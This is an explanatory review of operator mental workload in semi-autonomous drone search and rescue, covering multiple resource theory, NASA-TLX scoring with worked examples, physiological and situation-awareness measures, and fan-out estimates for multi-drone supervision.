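# Operator workload in semi-autonomous drone rescue, and whether AI interpretation reduces it

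## What a rescue drone operator does and what mental workload is

Rescue services use small drones to look for missing people. A typical drone carries a color camera and a thermal camera, which shows differences in surface temperature, and sends both pictures live to a screen on the ground. Many are semi-autonomous, meaning they hold their position and fly a preset route by themselves while a person supervises and can take over. People still have to choose where the drone goes, watch the picture, work out whether a pale smudge is a hiker or a warm rock, and tell the searchers on foot where to walk. Developers now offer software that does part of the monitoring, in the hope that operators will have less to do and will overlook fewer people.

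Drone searches have become routine in some countries. Trong-Johansen and Huse (2026) report in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* ("These people use drones to find you") that the Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025, and that volunteers now fly drones in almost every Norwegian rescue operation. Nilsen, a police superintendent, reports in *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations* that Norwegian police drone pilots found 63 missing people in 2023, the first full year of their national service. That was 0.88 per pilot, compared with 0.11 per pilot per year during an earlier trial in three districts. Nilsen credits new search techniques but calls the evidence anecdotal. This caution is justified because thermal cameras also improved, the police selected pilots for vigilance and spatial ability, and crews could now fly beyond their own line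 of sight.

### From call-out to find

When a hiker goes missing, the agency in charge spends about an hour working out who is available and dividing up the search area, according to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023), which draws on more than two dozen real incidents. A drone crew already on the scene often uses that hour to fly a quick, coarse map, because satellite pictures may be out of date.

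Search coordinators use statistics on lost people to decide where to begin. In Norway, they draw a figure like a bicycle wheel on the map, centered on the hiker's last known position. The hub marks the radius within which searchers found a quarter of comparable missing people, and the rim marks the radius for three quarters. Trails, roads and streams are the spokes, and cabins and campsites are the reflectors. The drone crew gets part of this wheel to search, such as a trail or a campsite.

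Nilsen advises the pilot to climb first and turn slowly on the spot with the thermal camera running, which takes little time and may show a person in the open. The pilot then flies a systematic pattern. Around a campsite, the pilot spends three to four minutes flying three triangles with 60-meter sides, so that the camera can see behind each tree from three directions. Over wider ground, the drone flies parallel lanes, which most systems can do automatically.

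Meanwhile, someone watches the picture. From the recommended height of 100 meters, an adult lying down is about 20 pixels long in a thermal image 640 pixels wide. The image covers about 60 meters of ground from bottom to top, so at the recommended speed of 2 to 5 meters per second, a spot on the ground crosses the screen in 12 to 30 seconds. The hiker may appear at any edge of the image, but an eye-movement study that Nilsen cites found that untrained pilots look mostly at the upper center. Rocks and tree trunks that stored the day's heat stand out against the cool ground, while a sleeping bag can hide a person almost completely.

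The crew then has to judge any possible sighting. *How drones support mountain search and rescue teams* (O'Neill, 2024) describes a search in the English Peak District for a spaniel that had run off a cliff. Ten minutes into the flight, the thermal camera picked up a warm spot just outside the search area. The daylight zoom camera showed nothing, but the crew moved the drone for a better view rather than flying on, and found the dog wedged behind a tree. A rescuer then went down on a rope.

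An operator's job changes after a confirmed find. Aerospace America reports that after Darren Keralla, who heads a volunteer drone unit in Colorado, located two teenage hikers by their body heat as darkness fell, his work became mostly communication. He determined their coordinates for the ground team, let one teenager's father talk to them through the drone's loudspeaker, and lit their way as they walked out.

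In many searches, the live flights find nothing, and the drone then photographs whole sectors from straight above. A single survey can produce 1,000 to 50,000 images, which team members go through one by one at a large monitor. Rescuers call this "squinting," and it commonly lasts hours, according to Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*. Squinters may already be tired from the search, and they miss objects or fail to examine the whole frame. Software can help. In Glencoe, Scotland, a drone team from the English Lake District came in weeks after a ten-day search for a walker had failed. A program that picks out colors unusual for the landscape flagged a spot in the pictures from the first flight. Nobody could tell from the image what it was, so the team sent a second drone to the coordinates and found the walker's body.

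### Why one drone may need three people

All these steps need hands and eyes at the same time. Weber County SAR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Standard Operating Procedures* (2023), for a sheriff's rescue team in Utah, divides them among several people. The pilot in command is responsible for the safety of one aircraft and may not take on a second. A visual observer watches the drone and the surrounding airspace. A payload operator can steer the cameras from a second controller, while a search technician watches the video on a larger screen and makes sure the crew has covered the ground properly. On bigger missions, an air commander handles communication between the pilots and incident command, so that requests and questions reach the crew through one person. The team calls this arrangement a "sterile cockpit," a term borrowed from airliners, because nobody distracts the people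 flying.

Hunter Ray, an aerospace engineer and rescue volunteer in Boulder who has field-tested software for one-person searches, told Aerospace America that some operations need up to three people per drone. One flies the drone, while the other two direct the search, study the images, communicate with the rest of the response and gather other information about the missing person. Few rescue groups can fill every post, and each person working with the drone leaves one fewer to search on foot. For this reason, Cooper and Goodrich (2008), in *Towards Combining UAV and Sensor Operator Roles in UAV-Enabled Visual Search*, set out to combine the jobs of pilot and image watcher.

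In a small team the roles merge anyway, and "operator" means one person who flies, watches and judges. In training, Nilsen saw police pilots struggle to follow a flight pattern by hand while staying alert for a figure on the screen, especially in the triangle pattern. Hart, Banks and colleagues point out in *Understanding human decision-making when controlling UAVs in a search and rescue application* that researchers had long paid little attention to how the person reading the sensor picture reaches a decision.

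### Mental workload, and why the ears can help the eyes

The police pilots ran short of attention. Mental workload is how much of a person's limited attention and memory a task takes up; "cognitive load" means the same thing here. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, treat it in terms of supply and demand. Performance holds steady as long as a person has more capacity than the tasks require. Once demand exceeds capacity, performance drops further as demand rises. Researchers sometimes call the point where demand passes capacity the "red line." Nobody has found a single scale for locating it, so studies use questionnaires, body sensors and extra tasks to estimate how close a person is.

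The total demand is only part of the story, because it also matters which capacities two tasks share. Driving while listening to the news is much easier than driving while reading the same news in print. Christopher Wickens, the psychologist behind much of this work, built multiple resource theory on such observations. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens distinguishes tasks along four lines:

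- whether the task involves perceiving and thinking, or choosing and making a response
- whether the material is spatial or verbal
- whether it comes in through the eyes or the ears
- for the eyes, whether it needs sharp central vision or the wider field that keeps a walker upright

Two tasks compete wherever they fall on the same side of a line. A simple version of the model scores a pair of tasks from 0 to 8. Each task adds 0, 1 or 2 points for difficulty, and the pair gets another point for each line where both tasks fall on the same side.

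Suppose an operator is scanning a thermal picture (difficult, 2 points) when a short message arrives from the command post (easy, 1 point). If the message comes as text, both tasks involve perception, use the eyes and need sharp central vision. These three overlaps add 3 points, for a total of 6. If it comes over the radio, the tasks share only the perceptual stage, which adds 1 point, for a total of 4. The scores can rank one arrangement against another, but they cannot show whether either is acceptable.

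Wickens, Dixon and Chang tested the idea on 36 student pilots in a simulator. Each pilot had to steer a drone between waypoints, search the ground for camouflaged bunkers and monitor four gauges that occasionally went out of range. One group worked without help, a second heard its instructions and an alarm for each failing gauge, and a third had an autopilot. With one drone to fly, the audible alarms cut the time to notice a failing gauge from 7.2 to 3.6 seconds but did not improve the search. Pilots with alarms spotted 45 percent of the bunkers, compared with 57 percent in the group without help. The autopilot group, freed from steering, spotted 92 percent. The study simulated military reconnaissance at 6,000 feet with about a dozen pilots per group, so the percentages do not carry over to a mountain rescue, but Nilsen describes the same conflict between steering and looking.

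Sound has also been a useful supplement elsewhere. Donmez, Cummings and Graham cite a meta-analysis of 43 studies in which presenting the same information through sight and sound, or sight and touch, improved performance. But in an earlier experiment with the same simulator, alarms did not help while pilots were zoomed in on a target, the most demanding part of the job. The pilots heard the tone and continued what they were doing. Wickens also lists the opposite problem, in which a sound draws attention away from something more important.

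### Supervision and the trouble with too little work

An autopilot changes the operator's job from steering to supervisory control, in which a person plans what the machine should do, programs it, monitors it, diagnoses problems, steps in if necessary and learns from the experience. Airline crews went through this change earlier. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* describes how automation relieved them of having too many things to do and gave them the task of overseeing functions they no longer performed.

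Overseeing a drone takes situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator notices the battery reading, understands that the aircraft is far out and will face a headwind on the way back, and anticipates that it will not finish the lane. The cockpit paper argues that this awareness takes mental effort and so is part of the workload. Software that removes a manual task can therefore leave much of the workload in place.

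Automation can also remove knowledge the operator used to pick up without effort. Cooper and Goodrich had eight people watch simulated video from a drone on a preprogrammed route. They picked out the targets easily, but when they were asked afterward to draw where the drone had flown, their paths looked almost random. Pencil notes helped them with the turns but hardly with scale or location. The study was small and informal, but in a real search the loss would be serious because the operator would not know which slopes the camera had yet to cover.

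Too little work can also do harm by boring the operator, a problem called underload. Wickens describes spare capacity as the ideal state because it leaves something in reserve for surprises, but that holds only while the operator is still paying attention. People are poor at watching for rare events that come without warning, and their detection rate commonly slips within the first half hour of a watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A rescue flight over empty forest is this sort of watch. An operator relieved of the flying, the radio and the first look at the images may be well below the red line and still miss the hiker.

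### Where AI interpretation comes in

How much automation helps an operator thus depends on which part of the work it takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. In a drone search, an automatic survey flight that photographs a sector gathers information, and judging that a warm shape is a person is analysis. The operator or the software then chooses whether to take a closer look or fly on, and the drone carries out that choice by stopping, circling or continuing.

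AI interpretation belongs to the second stage. It is software that turns sensor data into statements about the scene, such as "person lying at this spot." The Glencoe program, which flagged odd colors and left everything else to the team, is a simpler version. Many systems go further. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search in which one operator supervises several drones and sets two confidence thresholds for the software that detects people. When a detection passes the upper threshold, the drone stops, sends an alert and waits for the operator. If it passes only the lower one, the drone scans further around the spot and sends an alert that expires after a while. If confidence stays low, the drone dismisses the detection and moves on, which means the software has chosen an action as well as analyzed an image. The operator decides on every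 target the system holds for approval, but a busy operator may never see a low-confidence one.

The main questions for a rescue service considering such software are whether it reduces the operator's workload and whether fewer people go unfound. A lower workload does not necessarily mean that fewer people are missed. An operator who stops searching the picture and waits for alerts has an easier shift, but will find only the people the software detects.

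## How workload and situation awareness are measured

Questionnaires, secondary tasks and body sensors can produce different workload results for the same flight, so a claim that detection software reduces an operator's workload depends on how researchers measured it. Researchers need to test situation awareness separately, because an operator can feel comfortable while knowing little about the state of the search.

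### Ratings and the NASA-TLX

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s for studies of aircrews. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it and found that it had spread far beyond aviation. Hart and Staveland's original paper, *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance. Workload therefore depends on the operator as well as the task, and the same thermal picture can be more work for a novice than for an experienced pilot.

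After a flight, the operator marks a position on each of six lines, which researchers convert to numbers from 0 to 100:

- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, looking and searching the task took
- **Physical demand:** how much pushing, pulling, turning and controlling it took
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the operator felt
- **Performance:** how successful the operator feels, from good (0) to poor (100)
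- **Effort:** how hard the operator had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well
- **Frustration:** how discouraged, irritated or stressed the operator felt

The performance scale on the NASA-TLX confuses people because a high score means the operator thinks the flight went badly. NASA warns participants about this in its instructions.

The operator then compares the scales two at a time. Six scales make 15 pairs, and in each pair the operator picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The overall score is:

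weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Hart and Staveland added the weights because people mean different things by workload. Some think of time pressure, others of effort, and some assume that if they did well, the work must have been light. A factor can have a high weight but a low rating. In one tracking task, participants named physical demand as the main source of their workload but rated it at only 26, because the whole task was easy.

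### A worked example

Suppose an operator searches a forest with a thermal camera, first without software and then, on a similar flight, with software that marks warm spots. The numbers below are invented. The operator makes the 15 comparisons only once, after the first flight, which NASA allows for versions of the same task.

| Scale | Weight | Rating without software | Rating with software |
|---|---|---|---|
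| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 60 |
| Effort | 4 | 70 | 55 |
| Temporal demand | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Performance | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Weighted score** | | **65.3** | **56.7** |
| **Unweighted score** | | **50.0** | **49.2** |

For the first flight, the weighted sum is 400 + 280 + 180 + 80 + 40 + 0 = 980, and dividing by 15 gives 65.3. The unweighted score, often called the raw TLX, is the average of the six ratings, 300 ÷ 6 = 50.

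The software cut workload by almost 9 points on the weighted score but hardly changed the raw score. The results differ because the operator found the searching easier but the false alarms irritating, and frustration counts for a sixth of the raw score but only a fifteenth of the weighted one. Neither result is wrong, but the weights may be out of date. If the operator had repeated the comparisons after the second flight and ranked frustration just behind mental demand, the second weighted score would have been 60.3, and the improvement would have been only 5 points.

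A scale that loses all its comparisons drops out of the score, however high its rating, and no scale can carry more than a third of the total weight.

Many researchers skip the comparisons to save time (*Investigating the Task Load*, 2025). The usability research firm MeasuringU describes the evidence on this shortcut as mixed, with the raw score more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others, and no different in the rest. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) treats weighting as the method for cases where the six scales differ noticeably in importance. A drone search seems to be such a case, since the operator mostly sits or stands and looks at a screen. Readers need to know which score each study used before comparing results.

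### Points, percent and missing scales

The drop from 65.3 to 56.7 in the example is 8.7 points, or 13 percent. The percentage is less meaningful because 0 on the NASA-TLX is the end of a line marked "Low," not an absence of workload. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. Hart and Staveland caution that their numbers do not form a ratio scale, on which 60 would be twice as much as 30, and that even equal steps along the line may not be equal steps in workload. The percentage also depends on the starting score, so a 10-point drop is 33 percent from a score of 30 but 12.5 percent from 80. A claim that software "cut workload by a third" may therefore describe a small change in work that was easy to begin with.

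When Hart and Staveland gave the questionnaire in different forms, ratings averaged 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, although the ranking of the tasks stayed nearly the same. Ratings four weeks apart correlated at 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalog of robotics research questionnaires called the HRI Scale Database, lists a test of validity for the 1986 manual but no measure of reliability, so this retest is useful evidence. It supports comparing the same people on the same form with and without a piece of software, but gives little support for comparing a score of 55 in one laboratory with a score of 62 in another.

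Some studies use only a few of the six scales. In the forest example, the average of mental demand and effort alone falls from 75 to 57.5, twice the drop in the weighted score, and it omits the operator's irritation. Hart and Staveland found that each of the six scales was the main source of workload in at least one of their experiments. It is reasonable to leave out physical demand when people work with a mouse and keyboard, but omitting frustration and time pressure is harder to defend in a trial of software that sends alerts, because alerts could easily raise both.

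Another weakness is that operators normally give the ratings after the flight, when memory favors the most intense moments and the last ones, even though the six ratings take less than a minute and the comparisons about two more. Showing operators a replay helps. NASA reports that people who rated a simulated flight later, while watching a re-creation of it, gave much the same ratings as they had during the flight. An alternative is the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, in which the operator picks one of five levels from underused to overloaded. It takes only seconds, so researchers can repeat it often, but its single number doesn't show where the load comes from.

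### Secondary tasks

Researchers use a secondary task to measure spare capacity. While searching the thermal picture, the operator also does something minor, such as pressing a button at every tone. Missed tones, or slower responses than when doing the button task alone, show that the search is taking up attention that would otherwise be free. Researchers can track the delay or the number of missed tones from minute to minute.

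Adding a secondary task to measure workload also increases it. *Correlation Between Physiological and Performance-Based Metrics to Estimate Pilots' Cognitive Workload* (Hebbar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) found that an extra task raised workload significantly in a flight simulator study with 12 people. Few rescue teams would accept that during a real search. A secondary task also measures demand only on the kind of attention it shares with the main task. For example, Wickens's theory predicts that an operator whose eyes are fully occupied may still answer every tone promptly.

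A secondary task can fail to detect a large change in workload. In *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026) had 14 airline pilots correct the aircraft's altitude whenever it drifted while they remembered headings they heard over the radio. At the easiest level, pilots dialed in each heading as they heard it. At the hardest, they dialed in the heading from three commands earlier. The pilots rated the hardest level as far more demanding, but their reaction times to altitude drift did not change significantly.

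Measurement can avoid intruding on the operator's work by using a chore that is already part of the job. Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, in which five aerospace students searched for wildfires with several simulated drones. Over three 10-minute phases, the fleet grew from three drones to more than six. The researchers computed a task index by counting neglected maintenance. Each drone added half a point or a full point for each of three problems: poor navigation accuracy, a weak radio link and low fuel. It also added a full point each for being on hold, having no team and having no active sensor, for a maximum of 6 points per drone.

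The index rose from phase to phase, as it should have. But it also jumped whenever new drones arrived, because a drone without a team adds points before the operator has had a chance to neglect it, and a larger fleet can add more points. The index therefore reflects both how much work is waiting and how much capacity the operator has left. Planke and colleagues also tried counting mouse clicks, which leveled off between the second and third phases even though the students rated the third as harder. The click count cannot rise further once an operator is clicking as fast as possible.

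### Body signals

Sensors on the body can record continuously without interrupting the operator, but every signal they pick up has causes besides mental work.

**Pupil size.** Pupils widen when people think hard, and also when the light dims. To test whether the two effects can be separated, Hebbar and colleagues gave 21 people memory and arithmetic tasks of increasing difficulty, in a dark room and in one where the lights went on and off at random. Measures of pupil fluctuation were higher for the hardest memory task than for the easiest, even in changing light. The rates of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) and of jumps between them did not differ. The participants were looking at a poster on a wall, though. Separating the effects is much harder for an outdoor operator who glances between a bright sky and a dark screen.

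**Gaze.** Eye trackers also record where people look and in what order. Planke and colleagues used visual entropy, which measures how unpredictable that order is:

H = −Σ p(i) Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of looks that start at area i of the screen, and p(j|i) is the chance that the next look goes to area j. An operator who always checks the drones in the same order has an entropy of 0. If the next look is equally likely to go to any of four areas, the entropy is 2 bits. The idea is that overloaded people lose their routine, which raises entropy. But with eight areas the maximum is 3 bits, so entropy can also rise just because there are more drones to look at.

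**Heart rate and its variability.** Under mental load, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly. Heart rate variability is the spread of the time intervals between beats, commonly measured as their standard deviation. Measuring it requires a fairly long recording, because at 60 beats per minute a six-second window contains only about six intervals. Physical effort also changes the heartbeat, so readings from a rescuer who has just carried a drone up a hill may not reflect mental load alone.

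**EEG** records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and analysts sort the signal by frequency. As work gets harder, theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second) usually grow stronger at the front of the head, and alpha waves (8 to 12) usually weaken toward the back. Planke and colleagues divided one by the other to get an index every five seconds. Blinks, movement and nearby electronics disturb the recording. Cheap headsets have made EEG studies easy to run, but the results are not always convincing. *Cognitive Workload and Interface Performance* (Suvipra Singh, 2025) reports that novices' "stress" rose by up to 45 percent when they flew with virtual reality goggles. The study had only nine pilots across three skill levels, so one unusual person could shift a group's average, and percentages of a stress score have the same problem as percentages of a NASA-TLX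 score.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the front of the brain is carrying. Active areas draw in more oxygen-rich blood. The signal also changes with practice. In *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft* (Tang, Si and colleagues, 2022), 41 trainees flew simulated drone routes once a day for five days. The average time for the whole task fell from 464 to 289 seconds, and the peak of oxygenated blood on the left side of the brain fell by about half. By the fifth day, that peak was lower than in experienced pilots. A reading that indicates heavy load at first may therefore need to be reinterpreted after a few days of practice.

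### What the validation studies found

To validate a body signal, researchers change the difficulty of a task and check whether the signal changes too. Two studies did this with drones. Planke and colleagues used their wildfire mission, and *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021) used a search-and-rescue simulation. In the rescue simulation, 14 people flew a simulated plane while working with three drones. About every 20 seconds, a drone sent nine small gray images, and the participant judged whether any showed a person. Participants also followed headings and memorized radio channels. Each flew four eight-minute missions, alternating between low and high load. Hamann and colleagues recorded the most signals, using eight methods at once in an airliner simulator.

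| Measure | Planke and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Hamann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 students | 14 volunteers | 14 airline pilots |
| Ratings | Differed between all three phases | Higher under high load | Differed between all four levels |
| Heart rate | Not recorded | Rose | Rose at the two harder levels |
| EEG | Theta-to-alpha ratio rose in each phase | Faster waves rose, theta and alpha did not clearly change | Theta rose, alpha did not clearly change |
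| Gaze | Less predictable after phase one, then level | More fixations, each shorter | No effect |
| Pupil | Not reported | Widened | Not reported |
| fNIRS | Not recorded | Not recorded | Best signal told apart five of six pairs of levels |

Only the ratings worked in all three. In the cockpit study, the pilots knew which difficulty level they were flying, and this may partly explain why they rated the harder levels higher. Hamann and colleagues also count heart rate variability among the more successful signals, but the measure that did well in their study was the average time between beats, which is heart rate in another form. Three measures of how much the intervals varied showed no effect, and a fourth did not distinguish between any two levels.

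In the wildfire study, the task index correlated with the EEG index at 0.63 and with visual entropy at 0.65 over the course of the mission. An equal mix of the two measures correlated with it at 0.73, so the mix accounts for about half of the variation in the task index. These figures are averages over five people, and the individual values for EEG alone ranged from 0.35 to 0.88.

The order of the phases is also a problem. Everyone flew the easy phase first and the hard phase last, so any upward drift over half an hour would look like rising workload. When the students rested afterward, their average EEG index stayed near its second-phase level instead of returning to its starting level. Planke and colleagues suspect that the students did not rest properly. Tiredness or drift in the signal would produce the same pattern, and the study does not show which explanation is correct.

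### Recognizing overload in a new person

Designers of adaptive systems want software that can recognize from body signals, in real time, that an individual operator is overloaded, so that the drone can take over some of the work. This software is a classifier: it learns from labeled examples of low and high load, then labels new data. Only in the rescue simulation, one of the three studies, was a classifier trained, and its reported accuracy depended heavily on how it was tested.

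Singh and colleagues cut the recordings into six-second windows, 80 per mission. When they shuffled each person's windows before splitting them into training and test data, the best classifier was right 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. But shuffling puts windows from the same mission in both sets, so the classifier can learn, for example, how a person's heart was beating during the second mission without learning anything general about workload.

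A fairer test is to train the classifier on the first two missions and test it on the last two, as would happen in real use. Accuracy then fell to about 60 percent. For people who were not in the training data, it was 57 percent. Singh and colleagues also report 59.8 percent for classification across people, but the training data for that test included the first two missions of the people tested, so it does not measure accuracy on new people. They also chose which signals to use by looking at the whole data set, including the test missions, so even the low figures may be slightly too high.

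At 60 percent accuracy, a system that offered help whenever the classifier reported high load would be wrong in four windows out of ten. Averaging over several minutes might help, though Singh and colleagues did not test this. Used alone, the heart signals gave the best results and the eye tracker the worst, which is a problem for monitoring operators with a camera on the screen.

None of the three studies trained a classifier on one task and tested it on another, so we don't know how well one would transfer from a simulator to a mountainside. The differences in the table suggest it would do poorly. A classifier that relied on the faster brain waves in the rescue simulation might not detect the same pattern in the cockpit, and one based on gaze would have had no usable gaze data there. For now, these systems need calibration for each person and task, probably with new data each day.

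### Situation awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. While the operator flies a simulated search, the researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask a few questions about the current state of the task. They check the answers against the simulator's records, and the flight continues.

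Good questions test what the operator notices, understands and anticipates. In a drone search, the researchers might ask how high the drone is flying, which part of the sector the camera has yet to cover, and whether the battery will last to the end of the lane. They decide in advance how close an answer must be, perhaps within 10 meters for the height, and mark each answer right or wrong. An operator who gets 18 of 24 questions right scores 75 percent. Scores for the three kinds of question are worth reporting separately, because an operator can know the drone's height every time and still fail to see that the battery will run out.

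SAGAT compares what operators believe with what is true, which a questionnaire about feelings cannot do. It requires freezing the task, which is not possible with a real drone in flight, so it is used in simulators. Once operators know what kind of questions to expect, they may start memorizing numbers they would normally look up. The score also depends on memory, so an operator who cannot recall the battery level but would have checked the display at the right moment loses a point, even though the gap might never have mattered. Cooper and Goodrich used a looser version of the same idea, asking people to sketch the drone's route after the flight.

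Self-rating is much simpler. After the wildfire mission, five students rated their situation awareness and workload in each phase. Average situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 to 4.0, while average workload rose from 2.9 to 5.9 to 7.8. Both trends would be expected as the fleet grew, but the students gave all the ratings in one sitting, so both may reflect the same impression that the mission got harder.

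More seriously, people rating their own awareness cannot report what they failed to notice. During the mission, students sometimes left a faulty drone alone because they assumed the automation would handle the fault. A student who believed that had no reason to report poor awareness. Likewise, an operator who has flown past the missing hiker may rate the flight highly because nothing seemed to go wrong. Self-ratings are best treated as a measure of confidence, and comparing them with SAGAT scores shows whether that confidence was justified.

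### When the measures disagree

Ratings, body signals and performance commonly give conflicting results, which researchers call dissociation. Often, none of the measurements is faulty.

When performance holds steady as workload rises, the usual reason is extra effort. Hebbar and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots flew in different visibility conditions. Their performance scores stayed similar while their body signals changed, presumably because they worked harder to keep up their results. In the cockpit study, too, average ratings on the five-step scale rose significantly from each level to the next, from 1.2 at the easiest to 4.0 at the hardest, but accuracy in the heading task dropped clearly only at the hardest level. The pilots could meet the rising demand with more effort until their spare capacity ran out, as the supply-and-demand view of workload predicts.

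Performance can also change while workload ratings hardly move. Hart and Staveland cite a tracking experiment in which making the task harder had a very clear effect on performance but explained only about 9 percent of the variation in workload scores on an earlier version of their questionnaire. People may not notice that they are doing worse, or may not count it as workload. Hart and Staveland also note that operators who feel overloaded may drop tasks or settle for a poorer result, which makes the work easier. For example, a drone operator who stops checking the edges of the picture could report a lower workload and miss more people.

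Timing explains other disagreements between measures. A rating sums up a whole phase in one number, while an EEG index changes every few seconds, so a short crisis can be obvious in the EEG index but not show up in the rating. Averages can also mislead. In the rescue simulation, the measures agreed for the group as a whole, with higher ratings, faster heart rates and worse flying under high load, but the classifier had trouble telling which load condition an individual was in during a given six-second period.

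The best measure therefore depends on the question. Volunteers' own ratings are the best evidence of whether they will find a long shift bearable, and a calm heartbeat is no reason to overrule someone who found the work exhausting. A secondary task that involves listening and speaking can show better than a questionnaire whether the operator has enough spare capacity to handle the radio too. Body signals are most useful for finding the moments when load rose, provided that researchers calibrate them for each person and compare them with a log of events. SAGAT is better for testing whether operators know what they have searched.

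None of these measures, including NASA-TLX, can show whether a search finds more people. To measure that, researchers have to count the finds, misses and false alarms in scenes where they know how many people are present.

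## How workload changes with more drones and more autonomy

Search drones that fly a pattern by themselves still need almost continuous supervision, according to *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023). An autopilot will keep flying its preset lanes even after a ground team has found a footprint in the next valley. Someone has to notice that the plan is out of date, draw a new route and check that the drone is flying it.

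Workload also depends on how a rescue service uses the time that automation saves. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) described a trend toward filling an operator's free time with more robots. Supervising one self-flying drone may be easier than flying a drone with a joystick, but supervising five may be harder.

### The fan-out estimate

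Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives the usual way to estimate it, using neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can keep working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

A drone alternates between the two, so one full cycle lasts neglect time plus interaction time. The operator is busy with that drone only during the interaction. Its share of the operator's attention is therefore:

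attention demand = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If every drone takes the same share, the number that fits is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the drone the operator is dealing with while the others fly unattended.

Suppose a drone can search for four minutes before it needs a new route (the neglect time), and setting the route takes one minute (the interaction time). Each drone then takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5. The operator spends a minute on each drone in turn and returns to the first just as it finishes its route. Doubling the neglect time with a better autopilot would raise the fan-out to 9, as would halving the interaction time with better controls.

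This estimate is too optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), who worked with soccer-playing robots, point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it assumes the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and never has to handle a false alarm.

An operator who switches to another drone has to work out where it is, which way it is facing and what it was doing. If that takes 15 seconds, each visit takes 75 seconds instead of 60, and the operator can attend to four drones in the five-minute cycle instead of five.

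**Simultaneous requests** cause waiting even when the operator has time to spare. In the earlier example of five drones without the switching delay, suppose both times vary randomly around their averages of four minutes and one minute. With the exponential distributions commonly used in queueing theory, the operator is idle about 20 percent of the time, but a drone that needs help waits 75 seconds on average because requests bunch together. On average, about one of the five drones is waiting its turn, so the rescue service gets the work of only four. With three drones, the average wait falls to 28 seconds, and the operator is free 45 percent of the time. Some of the operator's spare time is therefore needed to keep waits short.

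Making a drone wait for its operator matters more in some jobs than in others. A drone hovering over a forest loses battery while it waits, but one that has lost its GPS signal between two cliffs may not last 75 seconds. In practice, staffing has ranged from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared a fan-out estimate with what pilots could keep track of. Six experienced drone pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature city, where simulated drones inspected the outsides of five buildings on their own. The pilots had seven minutes to cover as many of 532 inspection points as they could while dealing with lost GPS signals and collision warnings. Each pilot worked with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers froze each session three times to test situation awareness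 with SAGAT questions.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from times measured in the simulator. They used a version of Olsen and Wood's estimate in *Fan-out*, which divides the time a robot stays active by the interaction time. They call 10.6 an upper bound because radio delays, poor video and the risk of a real crash would lengthen interactions.

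The pilots lost track of individual drones before they reached that number. Most of the drop in awareness came between 5 and 10 drones, though the pilots still had a fair idea of how the whole inspection was going. Fan-out is an estimate of how many drones a person can keep busy, and a person can keep a drone busy without knowing that its battery is low.

The fall in points per drone also suggests overload, though the task itself may explain some of it. Even with all 532 points, the largest fleet of 15 drones would have averaged only about 35 per drone, below the smallest fleet's 39.6. The table shows at most a tendency, because there were only six pilots and their workload ratings differed widely.

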